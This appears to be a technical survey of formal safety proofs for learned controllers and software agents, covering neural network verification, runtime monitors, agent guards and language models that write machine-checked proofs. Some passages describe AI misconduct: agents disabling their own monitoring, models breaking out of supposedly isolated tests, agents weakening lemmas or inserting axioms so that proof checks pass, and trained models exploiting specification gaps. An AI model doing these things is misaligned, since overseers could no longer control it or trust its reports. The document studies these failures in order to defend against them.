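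Closed-loop guarantees usually cover only a fixed time. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines safety over a set number of steps. Running the tools for longer does not remove the limit, because they overestimate the set of reachable states and the errors compound. Teuber and colleagues write that the time limits are measured in seconds rather than minutes or hours. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) sought a guarantee without a time limit for a drone whose network acts every half-second. One tool could not handle unlimited time and the other could not handle differential equations, so the study had to replace its goal with two simpler ones.

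An inductive invariant removes the time limit. Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, starts from a controller model that someone has already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. The model comes with an invariant J, and ModelPlex derives a monitor formula M from it. A network verifier then has to prove a single statement:

J(x) implies M(x, N(x)), for every state x.

If this holds, the model permits everything the network does in those states, so the model's safety proof applies to the network for runs of any length. For the corridor robot, this means that whenever d ≥ 0, either N(d) = 0, or d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ N(d) ≤ V. VerSAILLE proves M for all states in advance, whereas an override checks it for the current state in every cycle.

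Conditions such as v² ≤ 2Bd contain products of variables, but standard neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which approximates a nonlinear condition with linear ones, passes these to a standard verifier, and checks possible counterexamples against the original condition. They proved safety over unlimited time for some scenarios in an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark and listed the unsafe regions in others.

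Sirman and colleagues use Rocq for the part of the argument that concerns time. Their network has 192 hidden neurons and prescribes the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. The drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed a limit C, above which it can damage the kidneys. If c is the current concentration and p(D) is the most that a dose D can add, the network must satisfy

c + p(N(c)) ≤ C

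for every c from 0 to C and every plausible temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. For example, if the limit is 20 mg per litre, the current concentration is 8 and each 1,000 mg adds at most 15, the network may prescribe up to 800 mg. Marabou can check this condition because p(D) is a constant times D.

The Rocq proof is by induction on the number of doses. By the time the patient takes a new dose, the earlier ones have passed their peaks, so their contribution can only fall while the new dose adds at most p(D). As printed, the theorem counts only the doses given and omits any drug already in the blood at the start. The omission is probably easy to repair, because the condition on the network includes the starting concentration. The proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom, which Rocq does not check. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients as a demonstration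 and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

### One formula, used in both ways

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer compare the two approaches on the same system. Their network drives a car behind another in a single lane and chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. They proved a model of the car safe for trips of any length, derived the monitor formula, and searched for states in which the network's choice violates the formula. In 3.6 hours the verifier found almost 15,000 unsafe regions.

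They then used the formula as a monitor. In 1,000 simulated runs, the car in front braked hard, and every run began in a state from which braking could still prevent a collision. When the network alone controlled the car behind, that car crashed in 99.6% of the runs. With the monitor, it never crashed, whether the software replaced a rejected action with braking or chose the permitted action that the network gave the highest probability.

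The network's training had rarely included hard braking, so Prebet and colleagues trained a second network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in a simulation where other cars often made emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes, a small share of them caused by the simulator's coarse time steps. The 1,000 crash-free runs were therefore poor evidence that even this small network was safe.

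A proof about a network also depends on the software that turns the network's outputs into commands. In the networks supplied with the case study, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at half its target speed could "brake" and still speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks whose actions matched the written specification.

The approaches differ in what they require and what they guarantee:

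| Approach | Requires | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop network verification | The weights, a set of inputs and a condition on the output | Every single output for those inputs meets the condition |
| Closed-loop network verification | The weights and a model of the plant | Safety for a fixed time |
| Network verification with an inductive invariant | The weights, a model of the plant, an invariant and a monitor formula | Safety for unlimited time without a monitor |
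| Proved boundary | A model of the plant, an invariant, a monitor, a fallback and no way round them | Safety for unlimited time, whatever the network proposes |

Verifying the network is attractive when there is no obvious fallback, but engineers have to repeat the work after each retraining. A proof that relies only on a monitor to limit the network's outputs still holds after retraining, but the monitor must run in every cycle. Designers can also write a requirement once and use it in both a safety proof and a runtime monitor. In a chapter for the University of Oldenburg's *Colloquium on Design and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Adelt and colleagues (2026) derive formal contracts from structured English. The proof can assume that the learned component keeps its contract, and the monitor can enforce that contract at runtime.

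### Learned perception as an assumption

Each of these safety proofs assumes that the sensed state is correct. Suppose a learned vision system reports 60 cm of clear space ahead of the corridor robot when a glass door is 3 cm away. The monitor approves a speed of 25 cm/s, and the robot hits the door 0.12 seconds later. The theorem is still true, because it covers only cases where the reading is correct.

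If the error has a known limit, the proof can allow for it. With readings accurate to within 2 cm, the robot may drive when the reading is at least 7.5 cm. This works for an imprecise range sensor, but not for a vision system that sometimes misses a pedestrian.

Verifying the perception network itself requires a specification, but Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down the correct relation between input and output. Zheng and colleagues propose contracts that list the conditions under which a perception component should work, describe the uncertainty of its outputs and require it to report when it cannot determine an answer. Such a contract makes the assumption about perception explicit, and a monitor can check parts of it, but the contract does not prove that the component identifies pedestrians correctly.

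Certified Control, in which the monitor only checks signed sensor readings that the main controller selects, avoids the need to trust the perception software. Jackson and colleagues tested it on a car at one-tenth scale with a laser scanner, using paper confetti as snow. The controller identifies isolated points as snow, removes them and submits the rest as a certificate. The monitor then makes three checks:

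- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- Neighbouring points are no farther apart than fixed limits.

If a laser beam reaches a distant point, nothing stood in its way. If the gaps between points are at most 5 cm wide and 10 cm high, no obstacle both wider and taller than this can be within the stopping distance, because it would have left a larger gap.

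The monitor accepted certificates when confetti fell in front of the car and the road was otherwise clear. Jackson and colleagues then altered the controller so that it wrongly removed plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The certificate now had a gap, and the monitor rejected it.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that produces the certificate has 2,162. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines, so the specially written parts are much closer in size. But a conventional monitor that filtered out snow in the same way would also depend on the libraries being correct. Jackson and colleagues also simplified the monitor by having the controller sort the points before submitting them.

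A hand proof shows that the monitor's code performs the checks, and the solver Z3 confirmed, for up to 100 points, that the checks rule out an obstacle of the stated size. The guarantee covers only size and shape. The monitor can miss a tall, thin pole, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A bug in the controller can also produce a poor certificate and stop the car on an empty road. The design requires a controller that can supply evidence to justify its actions, which is difficult for a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

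### Agents that act through tools

The guard around a software agent can often avoid the perception problem by reading the relevant records directly. The state consists of records and permissions, and a step is a tool call. Suppose an agent can issue refunds, and a customer who paid p for an order has already received r back. The invariant is r ≤ p, and the guard permits a further refund x only if r + x ≤ p.

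This preserves the invariant if nothing changes r between the check and the payment. But if two agents check the same $100 order at the same time and each then refunds $60, the company pays back $120. So the guard must do the check and the payment in a single step.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) models an entire agent platform in Rocq. A program in this model cannot act on the outside world directly. It can only issue 14 kinds of request, such as a call to a language model, a memory operation or a web request, and an interpreter carries them out. The interpreter makes four checks before carrying out each request, including one for permissions, and performs three steps afterwards, such as recording where a result came from. If a check fails, the interpreter loops forever and the request has no effect.

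McCann's main theorem states that every program run by this interpreter satisfies a safety predicate. The predicate allows contact with the outside world only while a flag is true. The flag starts as false and becomes true when a check takes place. Because programs may run forever, the proof uses coinduction, a method for reasoning about infinite behaviour one step at a time. A second theorem extends the result to programs that supervise other programs, to any depth, and follows almost immediately because supervisors can issue only the same kinds of request. The development contains 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines, with no unproved steps.

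The predicate is weaker than its name suggests. McCann proves that it rejects a program that acts without any check. But in the printed definition, the flag becomes true whatever the result of the check, and nothing resets it. A program that ran one check, was refused permission and then sent any number of web requests would satisfy the predicate. The interpreter blocks refused requests and repeats the checks for each new one, so McCann could probably prove a stronger theorem about the interpreter.

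The proofs do not show that the checks enforce the right policy or that a language model's answers are correct. They also assume that programs have no other access to the outside world, an assumption that McCann leaves to a companion paper. McCann used testing, not proof, to compare the model with the running platform.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's workflow as a graph of steps, each with instructions for a language model and a list of the variables it reads and writes. Its Lean library first checks the structure, for example that no step reads a variable before an earlier step has produced it. The library then gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, and proves that the earlier steps establish every precondition. This can reveal that a step relies on a data field that no earlier step creates.

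The proof depends on the assumption that if a step's precondition holds, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. In the printed formula, this means only that such a result is possible, not that every run will produce one. Another weak point is that a language model writes the conditions from the English instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore also check actual runs, using Lean for precise conditions, Python programs for some others, and a language model as judge for conditions that exist only in English.

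They tested the method with five language models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification performed 11.94% better on average than those that failed, so the check seems to find faults that affect performance. But passing does not show that a workflow is safe, since one that deletes a company's backups in a consistent order would also pass.

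### Keeping the boundary out of the agent's reach

Unlike a robot that can only move its wheels, a software agent may be able to edit its guard, because the guard consists of files, settings and access rights like those the agent works with. The safety proof therefore needs a stronger invariant, which also requires that the guard is unchanged and that every tool call passes through it. If the refund agent gives itself direct access to the payment system, r ≤ p still holds at that moment, but the agent's next action can violate it because payments no longer have to pass through the guard.

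Jackson and colleagues likewise require the designers of any trusted component to show that nothing outside it can interfere with it. For the refund agent, the company could run the guard on a separate machine and give only the guard the password for the payment system. The agent must not have permission to change either arrangement.

Such separation can fail. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real systems during tests that people wrongly assumed were cut off from the internet. A proof that assumed the monitoring or isolation was in place would not have applied in these cases.

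### The objection from undecidability

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that mathematics itself rules out a general method for certifying advanced AI. The first argument uses Rice's theorem:

1. A generally intelligent system can carry out any computation that a computer can.
2. Safety depends on what a program does, not on how someone has written it, and some programs are safe while others are not.
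3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a property of this kind.
4. Therefore no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it is safe.

The theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. For any program Q, we can build a new program that simulates Q and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe if and only if Q halts, so an algorithm that could always recognise unsafe programs could also decide whether any program halts.

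A second argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. A formal theory that can describe a generally intelligent system must include arithmetic.
2. Any consistent theory of this kind, if a computer can list its axioms, leaves some true statements unproved.
3. Therefore some systems are safe although the theory cannot prove it.

The third step requires an unprovable statement about safety, and we can construct one. A program could search for a contradiction in the theory and do something unsafe if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the program is safe. But the theory cannot prove that the program is safe, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

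Real computers are finite, so in principle one could check all their states. Gumbau Mezquita attributes a reply of this kind to Melo and colleagues (2025), who propose restricting AI systems to finite designs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this makes any single system decidable, though the check may take impossibly long. But a system that modifies itself becomes a new system with each change. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, and by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary self-modification will preserve safety.

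The theorems are correct, but they concern algorithms that must give the right answer for every program. An engineer needs a proof only for the system about to go into use, and can choose a design that makes the proof possible. For example, Rice's theorem does not prevent a proof that a counter starting at 0 and increasing by 2 never equals 5. Differential dynamic logic is also incomplete, yet people have used it to prove robots and cars safe. Gumbau Mezquita explicitly allows that one can verify a fixed system at a given moment.

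A safety proof for a guard also covers programs that nobody can analyse. If the guard passes on only admissible actions, the combination of guard and program is safe for every program, including those whose own safety is undecidable. However, the guard may sometimes block a harmless action. The program can rewrite itself without affecting the proof, as long as it cannot change the guard. If the guard has to change as well, a checker can reject every new version that lacks a proof, but this will exclude some safe versions.

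Gumbau Mezquita calls such methods sacrifices because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. That is accurate, but refusing a safe update is usually a tolerable loss. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general intelligence could adequately supervise a general intelligence, so the problem would recur at every level. This may be true of a supervisor that has to judge everything the system does, but a guard has the easier task of comparing one proposed action with a fixed condition. For example, Certified Control's 32-line monitor can check evidence that it could not have found on its own.

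The reply works only for conditions that a guard can check from the state it sees, such as "refunds never exceed payments." The guard can't ensure that "the agent never helps anyone commit fraud", because an agent could assist a fraud through a series of refunds that each pass the check. To detect this, the guard would need a model of people and systems outside the company's database, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build one that is accurate enough.

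## Finding proofs with untrusted tools and checking them with a small program

Certified Control's short monitor checks evidence that a much larger program has selected. Engineers can obtain safety proofs in the same way. Finding a proof can take a person weeks, but a short program can check it by confirming one small step after another. It doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a numerical optimiser or a language model found the proof. If the finder made a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, and only the time spent on it is lost.

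### A certificate that one can check by hand

A mass on a spring with friction has position x and velocity y, which follow x′ = y and y′ = −x − y. It starts with x and y both between −1/2 and 1/2, and it must never reach x = 1. Suppose a numerical optimiser searches for a barrier certificate, a function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and that the motion never increases. It returns

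p = 1.4999998x² + 1.0000003xy + 0.9999999y² − 1.

Rounding the coefficients gives p = (3/2)x² + xy + y² − 1. Three short calculations show that this is a valid certificate:

- At the start, (3/2)x² is at most 3/8, and xy and y² are at most 1/4 each, so p is at most −1/8.
- One can rewrite p as (y + x/2)² + (5/4)x² − 1, which is at least 1/4 whenever x ≥ 1.
- The rate of change p′ is −x² − y², which is never positive.

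None of these steps depends on how the optimiser found its numbers. The certificate remained valid after rounding because it has slack, meaning that it satisfies the conditions with room to spare. The simpler function x² + y² has less slack, because its rate of change, −2y², is 0 whenever y = 0. If the optimiser returned 1.0000001x² + y², the rate would be 0.0000002xy − 2y², which is positive when x = 1 and y is a very small positive number, so the exact check would fail. Engineers who plan to check a numerical result exactly therefore search for one with slack.

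### Tactics

People have traditionally found proofs in a proof assistant by entering one tactic at a time and seeing what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", the user assumes P and Q, splits the conclusion into two goals, and proves each with the matching assumption. If the user offers the proof of P for the goal Q, the proof assistant reports an error.

Some tactics search for proofs themselves. One kind, called a hammer, translates the goal into the language of an external solver and, if the solver succeeds, rebuilds its argument as a proof that the kernel can check. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that the hammer for Rocq proves roughly 40% of the standard library without help, but that hammers are poorly suited to the logics used to verify concurrent programs. Most proofs about software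 have therefore needed a lot of expert labour. Published projects usually have three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, according to Tan (2026) in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

### Quantifier elimination

A proof in differential dynamic logic ends in statements about real numbers, which provers decide by quantifier elimination. This procedure turns a statement containing "for every" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without these phrases. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. A statement with no free variables reduces to true or false.

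The best-known method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which Collins published in 1975. It divides space into cells in which no polynomial in the statement changes sign, then tests one point in each cell. To decide whether x² − 3x + 2 ≥ 0 for every x, it finds the roots 1 and 2, which divide the line into five cells: the two roots and the three intervals they separate. At x = 1.5, in the middle interval, the polynomial is −0.25, so the claim is false.

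The number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 16 for two variables, 65,536 for four and more than 10¹⁹ for six. Davenport and Heintz proved in 1988 that no method of quantifier elimination can avoid such growth in the worst case. A model with position, speed, acceleration, a timer and a few symbolic constants can already be too large.

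Provers usually accept the decomposition algorithm's result without a checked proof. A single counterexample, such as x = 1.5, is enough to show that a claim about every x is false. But showing that a claim is true depends on the algorithm having found every cell, and checking that in a small kernel would require a long proof about the algebra behind the decomposition. KeYmaera X therefore relies on external programs such as Mathematica. Some true claims have short certificates. For example, x² − 4x + 5 is always positive because it equals (x − 2)² + 1. This does not always work, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

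### Certifying sets that a numerical tool has found

*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) combines numerical search with exact checking to certify control-invariant sets, which are sets of states in which the controller can always keep the system. Control engineers have fast tools for computing such sets, but these tools use rounded arithmetic, and proving their optimised code correct would take enormous effort. Hellwig and colleagues leave the tools unverified and prove the tools' results in differential dynamic logic.

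The tools represent a set of states as a zonotope. This consists of all points c + Gλ, where c is the centre, the columns of G are fixed vectors called generators, and each weight in λ lies between −1 and 1. In one dimension a zonotope is an interval, and in the plane it is a polygon that is symmetric about its centre. The method has four steps:

1. A numerical optimiser searches for the largest control-invariant zonotope of states and permitted inputs. Another program converts its coordinates to fractions.
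2. KeYmaera X computes a polynomial that approximates the motion over one control period and proves a bound on the error.
3. From the polynomial and the bound, one calculates a zonotope that contains every state the system can be in at the end of the period, and another that contains every state it passes through on the way.
4. One proves that the first of these lies inside the control-invariant set and the second inside the safe region.

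Hellwig and colleagues derive a proof rule by which these facts imply safety for any number of periods. The system may leave the control-invariant set between decisions, as long as it stays safe and returns by the next decision. This allows larger sets than a rule that keeps the system inside the set at every moment.

In the fourth step, quantifier elimination would be far too slow, since the zonotopes typically have ten to twenty generators. The method uses a witness instead. To show that every point c + Gλ lies in the zonotope with centre b and generators H, it is enough to find a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

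HΓ = G and b − c = Hβ,

and such that the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together add up to at most 1. The point c + Gλ is then equal to b + H(Γλ − β), and the weights Γλ − β all lie between −1 and 1.

For example, the interval from 0.5 to 2.5 has c = 1.5 and G = 1, and the interval from −3 to 3 has b = 0 and H = 3. The exact witness is Γ = 1/3 and β = −0.5, with a total of about 0.83. If a numerical solver returns Γ = 0.333, HΓ is 0.999 instead of 1. A solver that works in exact fractions would avoid this error but be orders of magnitude slower, so Hellwig and colleagues prove a rule that tolerates it. Correcting an error of 0.001 changes the weight by at most 0.001/3, so the rule requires the total to be at most 1 − 0.001/3, and 0.833 is well below that limit. With 20 generators, checking a witness takes only a few matrix multiplications, whereas testing every combination of extreme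 weights would involve more than a million points.

Hellwig and colleagues try the method on two systems, each with two state variables and a decision every 0.1 time units. One is a 1 kg mass that must stay within 1 metre of the origin and move no faster than 1 m/s. The other is a standard jet engine model in which the mass flow and pressure rise must each stay between −0.2 and 0.2. For the mass, the proved error in position after one period is about 0.0000001 metres. For the jet engine, the error in mass flow can reach 0.029, about a seventh of the permitted deviation.

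These examples do not yet demonstrate the whole method. Hellwig and colleagues checked containment by looking at plots, although they note that their witness rule could supply a formal proof. They report no running times, so the claim that KeYmaera X can check witnesses quickly rests on the simplicity of the calculation. The logical model also omits disturbances that the numerical tool includes. A disturbance of 0.1 m/s could shift the mass's position by a centimetre in one period, and the printed error bound does not allow for that shift.

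In the jet engine example, the equation contains −(3/2)x₁², but that term has a plus sign in the printed polynomial. This may be a misprint. If the software did use the printed polynomial, a sound checker would have had to widen the error bound to cover the difference, which might partly explain why the bound is so large.

### Proofs written by language models

A language model can also enter the tactics instead of a person. Kan and colleagues built Aria, a system that gives a general coding agent (Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7) one lemma at a time and lets it choose its own strategy. After each attempt, Aria checks the file with Rocq. If a step fails, Aria returns the line, the error message and the open goal, and the agent tries again, up to 30 times. Aria also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, because some tactics search forever. Kan and colleagues removed the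 original proofs and blocked the agent's internet access.

Their main test was the core of Iris, a Rocq library for verifying concurrent programs, in which a single lemma can take an expert hours or days. They also tested proofs about Rust's standard library, a library on regular languages called reglang, and parts of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean. The agent proved every lemma:

| Set | Lemmas | Proved at the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
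|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust standard library | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Lean version of Iris | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma. Earlier systems had proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

However, people had already written the lemmas and ordered them so that later ones could build on earlier ones, which is a large part of the work. The Lean test suggests how much this helps. It splits the material of 49 Rocq lemmas into 72 smaller ones, and the agent proved 90.3% of these at the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the Rocq versions. The original Rocq proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them in training, although Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases.

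Success depends heavily on the feedback a model receives. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to write a Lean program and a correctness proof for each of 423 specifications. With five attempts and no reasoning before it answered, the model solved 24.6%. When Yao let it reason, search Lean's mathematical library and build on all its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% within 10 calls and 95.0% within 50. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six open-weight models one attempt at each of 100 theorems, and none proved more than 12.

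Whole software projects are harder to verify than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. When agents had to write both the code and the proofs, the best one fully solved 27 projects. Failures were concentrated in tasks such as proving invariants that span several modules. Agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of first building a library of shared lemmas, and they sometimes broke proofs elsewhere when they rewrote a module.

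*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoCo-Prover two months later. CoCo-Prover tracks which lemmas depend on which, and a language model decides whether to attack a goal with Lean's automatic tactics, write a proof directly, propose a lemma that several goals can share, or look for a counterexample and backtrack. It solved up to 100% of the tasks in collections of single functions, and 60.5% of Vero's tasks when it was given the code and had to write only the proofs. It also cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest competing system.

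### What becomes cheap and what does not

Language models make it easy to find anything that a checker can reject when it is wrong. Suppose a model proposes v² ≤ 3Bd as an invariant for the robot with inertia. A robot moving at 20 m/s with B = 5 m/s² satisfies this condition 30 metres from a wall, but it needs 40 metres to stop. The preservation proof fails, so the model can try v² ≤ 2Bd instead. It can use the same trial and error to search for helper lemmas or to repair a proof after someone changes the code. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from ordinary programs and protocols, so it is less certain how well it works for differential equations.

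Failed proofs can also expose mistakes in a design. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) used an agent to invent a protocol for servers to agree on the order of commands, implement it, model it in Lean and prove the model safe. This took about 24 hours and would have cost about $199 at list prices. Modelling and proof used 91% of the tokens. While modelling older protocols, the agent found four safety flaws that, as far as Burgelin and colleagues know, nobody had reported.

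A checker cannot detect that a theorem states the wrong property or describes the wrong system. If a robot's brakes deliver 5 m/s² but someone enters B = 8 m/s², the checker will accept a proof that the robot can stop from 20 m/s within 25 metres, although the real robot needs 40. People still have to choose the safety property and make sure the model of the plant is accurate. Burgelin and colleagues chose the safety property for their protocol themselves, and they stress that an expert has to compare the Lean model with the protocol.

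Agents do much worse when they have to write the specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) pairs 500 real software issues with formal specifications. An agent that had to write its own specification did no better than an unaided baseline, and only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. Human experts make mistakes too. While building their collection, Ye and colleagues let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs uncovered several errors that manual review had missed.

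### How a checked proof can mislead

A proof assistant confirms that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms it is given. A person or agent who can edit those definitions or axioms can make the check succeed without proving the intended theorem.

The simplest way to leave a gap in a proof is to use a placeholder. Lean's "sorry" and Rocq's "Admitted" let users postpone a proof and carry on as if it were finished. Lean issues a warning, but people can easily overlook it in a large project, and every theorem that uses the unfinished lemma then depends on an unproved statement.

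An added axiom has the same effect. If a file contains the axiom "every run of this controller keeps d ≥ 0", the safety theorem follows in one line, and the kernel correctly accepts it. Axioms can also be legitimate, as long as the reader knows they are there. The proof about vancomycin doses, for example, explicitly assumes the network verifier's result.

Changes to the statement are harder to notice. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent with free access to a file can drop or weaken the lemma it should prove, and the file will still pass. The agent could replace d ≥ 0 with d ≥ −10. It could also keep the theorem's wording but change the definition of "safe" so that every state qualifies. In Lean, a new declaration can change what a symbol such as ≤ means for a particular data type.

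In other cases the theorem is genuine but describes a different program from the one that runs. Lean lets programmers tell the compiler to replace a function with another, usually faster, one, but does not check that the two agree. A proof about the original function therefore does not establish anything about the replacement.

A simple precaution is to list the axioms a theorem depends on, including any placeholders, which both Lean and Rocq can do. Aria blocks edits that introduce placeholders or forbidden axioms, and checks that the target lemma has not been removed or changed. Yao also rejects programs that hand part of the work to unverified outside code. Ye and colleagues copy only the parts an agent may edit into a fresh version of the project, and accept only axioms on an approved list. They then use fixed rules and a language model to look for declarations that make proofs trivial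 or disconnect them from the running code.

These precautions cannot help if the original specification is too weak. Tan trained models by rewarding them whenever the verifier for the programming language Dafny accepted their code. The share of accepted programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some programs exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their code using the verifier's feedback, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

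## Carrying the proof from the model to the running program

Even if the specification is right and the proof is sound, the code a machine runs can behave differently from the model that was proved safe. The safety proof for the corridor robot is about a model in which distances are exact real numbers and the controller may pick any permitted speed, but the robot runs machine code on a small processor. Engineers therefore have to show that this code does only what the model allows.

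### Refinement

A program refines a model if every run of the program, once its states are translated into model states, is a run the model allows. For example, the number 60,000 in a certain memory cell might translate to a distance of 6 cm. The comparison ignores steps that change nothing the model describes, such as copying a number.

Refinement preserves safety properties. If a run of the program ended in a collision, the corresponding run of the model would too, and the safety proof rules that out. Refinement is also transitive, so if the machine code refines the source code and the source code refines the model, the machine code refines the model.

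People usually prove refinement by simulation. They define a relation between program states and model states and show that it holds at the start. They also show that whenever the program takes a step, the model can take a matching step after which the relation still holds. The relation works like an inductive invariant for two systems running side by side.

A claim that something is possible in the model does not necessarily hold for a program that refines it, because the program may leave out the runs that make the claim true. For example, a program that always commands a speed of 0 refines the corridor model, although the robot never moves. Mitsch and colleagues' waypoint theorem, that at least one run of the model reaches the goal, may also be false of a program that refines the model.

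### Four gaps between a model and a program

A processor stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, so it can't represent every real number the model uses. The corridor robot measures time in milliseconds and speed in millimetres per second, so their product is in micrometres. With a cycle of 220 ms and a top speed of 250 mm/s, the robot may drive if the distance to the wall is at least 55,000 micrometres. A signed 16-bit integer can hold at most 32,767. If a programmer stored the threshold in one, it would typically become −10,536. Every distance would then pass the test, and the robot could drive into the wall at full speed.

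Floating-point numbers have a much larger range, but the processor rounds almost every result. For one controller, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) gives worst-case rounding errors of 0.146 at 16-bit precision and 0.0000174 at 32-bit. One remedy is to prove the property for real numbers first and then correct it for the largest possible error, as *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) does for control programs. The corridor robot can allow for rounding as it would for a known sensor error, by keeping a larger distance. An untrusted tool can find the error bounds, because a small program can check them. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes such a checker, FloVer, which its developers verified in the proof assistants Coq and HOL4.

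A second gap arises because the program has to make choices that the model leaves open. The program may make any choice the model leaves to the controller, such as which permitted speed to drive at, but it may not narrow what the model allows the environment to do. If the model allows any distance reading from 0 to 2 metres, the program has to handle every reading in that range.

The model and the running program also differ in timing. In the model, the controller reads the sensors, decides and acts in a single instant, and its next decision always comes within ε seconds. On a real robot, each of these steps takes time, and another program may delay them.

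Finally, a compiler translates the source code into machine code. Compilers are large programs, and a bug in one can turn a correct controller into an unsafe one.

### VeriPhy's chain of proofs

VeriPhy closes the gaps in arithmetic, choice and compilation with proofs, and deals with timing through a check while the robot runs. Its chain has four versions of the same program:

| Version | Numbers | Are choices still open? | Where the proof takes place |
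|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program in differential dynamic logic | Real numbers | Yes | KeYmaera X |
| The same program with machine arithmetic | Intervals of 32-bit integers | Yes | Isabelle/HOL |
| CakeML program | Intervals of 32-bit integers | No | HOL4 |
| Machine code for ARM or x64 processors | Intervals of 32-bit integers | No | HOL4 |

Once a user has proved the model safe, KeYmaera X generates a program that runs the untrusted controller, monitor and fallback in a loop. It also proves this program safe. Before the loop starts, the program checks that the constants and initial state satisfy the model's assumptions. After each command, it reads the sensors again and checks whether the plant has behaved as the model predicts.

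The corridor robot's last check includes the condition that at most ε seconds have passed. No theorem guarantees that a cycle will finish in time. The program detects a late cycle only afterwards, and by then the robot may already have hit the wall.

**A second check of the proof.** KeYmaera X cannot reason about machine integers, so Bohrer and colleagues moved the argument to Isabelle/HOL. KeYmaera X exports its proof, and a separate checker, which they verified in Isabelle/HOL, rechecks it. The proofs run to about 200,000 steps and would take days to check inside Isabelle/HOL, so the team compiled the checker to machine code, which checks the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. The checker accepts the statements about real arithmetic at the end of the proof without verifying them.

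Interval arithmetic changes the meaning of the program's arithmetic without changing its text. Each quantity becomes an interval between two 32-bit integers that is certain to contain the true value. To add two intervals, the software adds their lower bounds and their upper bounds separately. It computes these sums in 64 bits to detect any that are too large, which it replaces with infinity.

A comparison can now be true, false or unknown. "a < b" is true if every value in a's interval is below every value in b's, false if no value in a's interval is below any value in b's, and unknown otherwise. For example, if the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, the test for 5.5 cm is unknown. The corridor robot's monitor still accepts a stop command in that case, because the formula permits stopping at any distance and "unknown or true" is true.

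Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the interval calculation gives true or false, the formula over the real numbers has the same value. They claim nothing for the unknown case. The program treats an unknown result as a failed check, so it uses the fallback if the monitor's result is unknown and reports a violation if the plant check's result is unknown.

Interval arithmetic can also return "unknown" for a true statement. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, x ≤ x + y is always true. But the calculation ignores that both sides contain the same x. It compares only the interval for x, from 1 to 2, with the interval for x + y, from 1 to 3, and returns "unknown" because they overlap. The VeriPhy paper lists this example as true, which does not follow from its own rule. The mistake is harmless here, since an unknown result only causes unnecessary braking.

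The published program uses little of this flexibility. It treats each sensor reading as a single exact number, so the corridor robot's comparisons should be unknown only if a number becomes too large. The largest distance in the experiments, 75 cm, takes up 20 of the 32 bits.

CakeML is a functional programming language whose developers proved its compiler correct in HOL4. The CakeML program makes the choices that the checking program leaves to the controller, and uses the fallback only when the monitor's result is not true.

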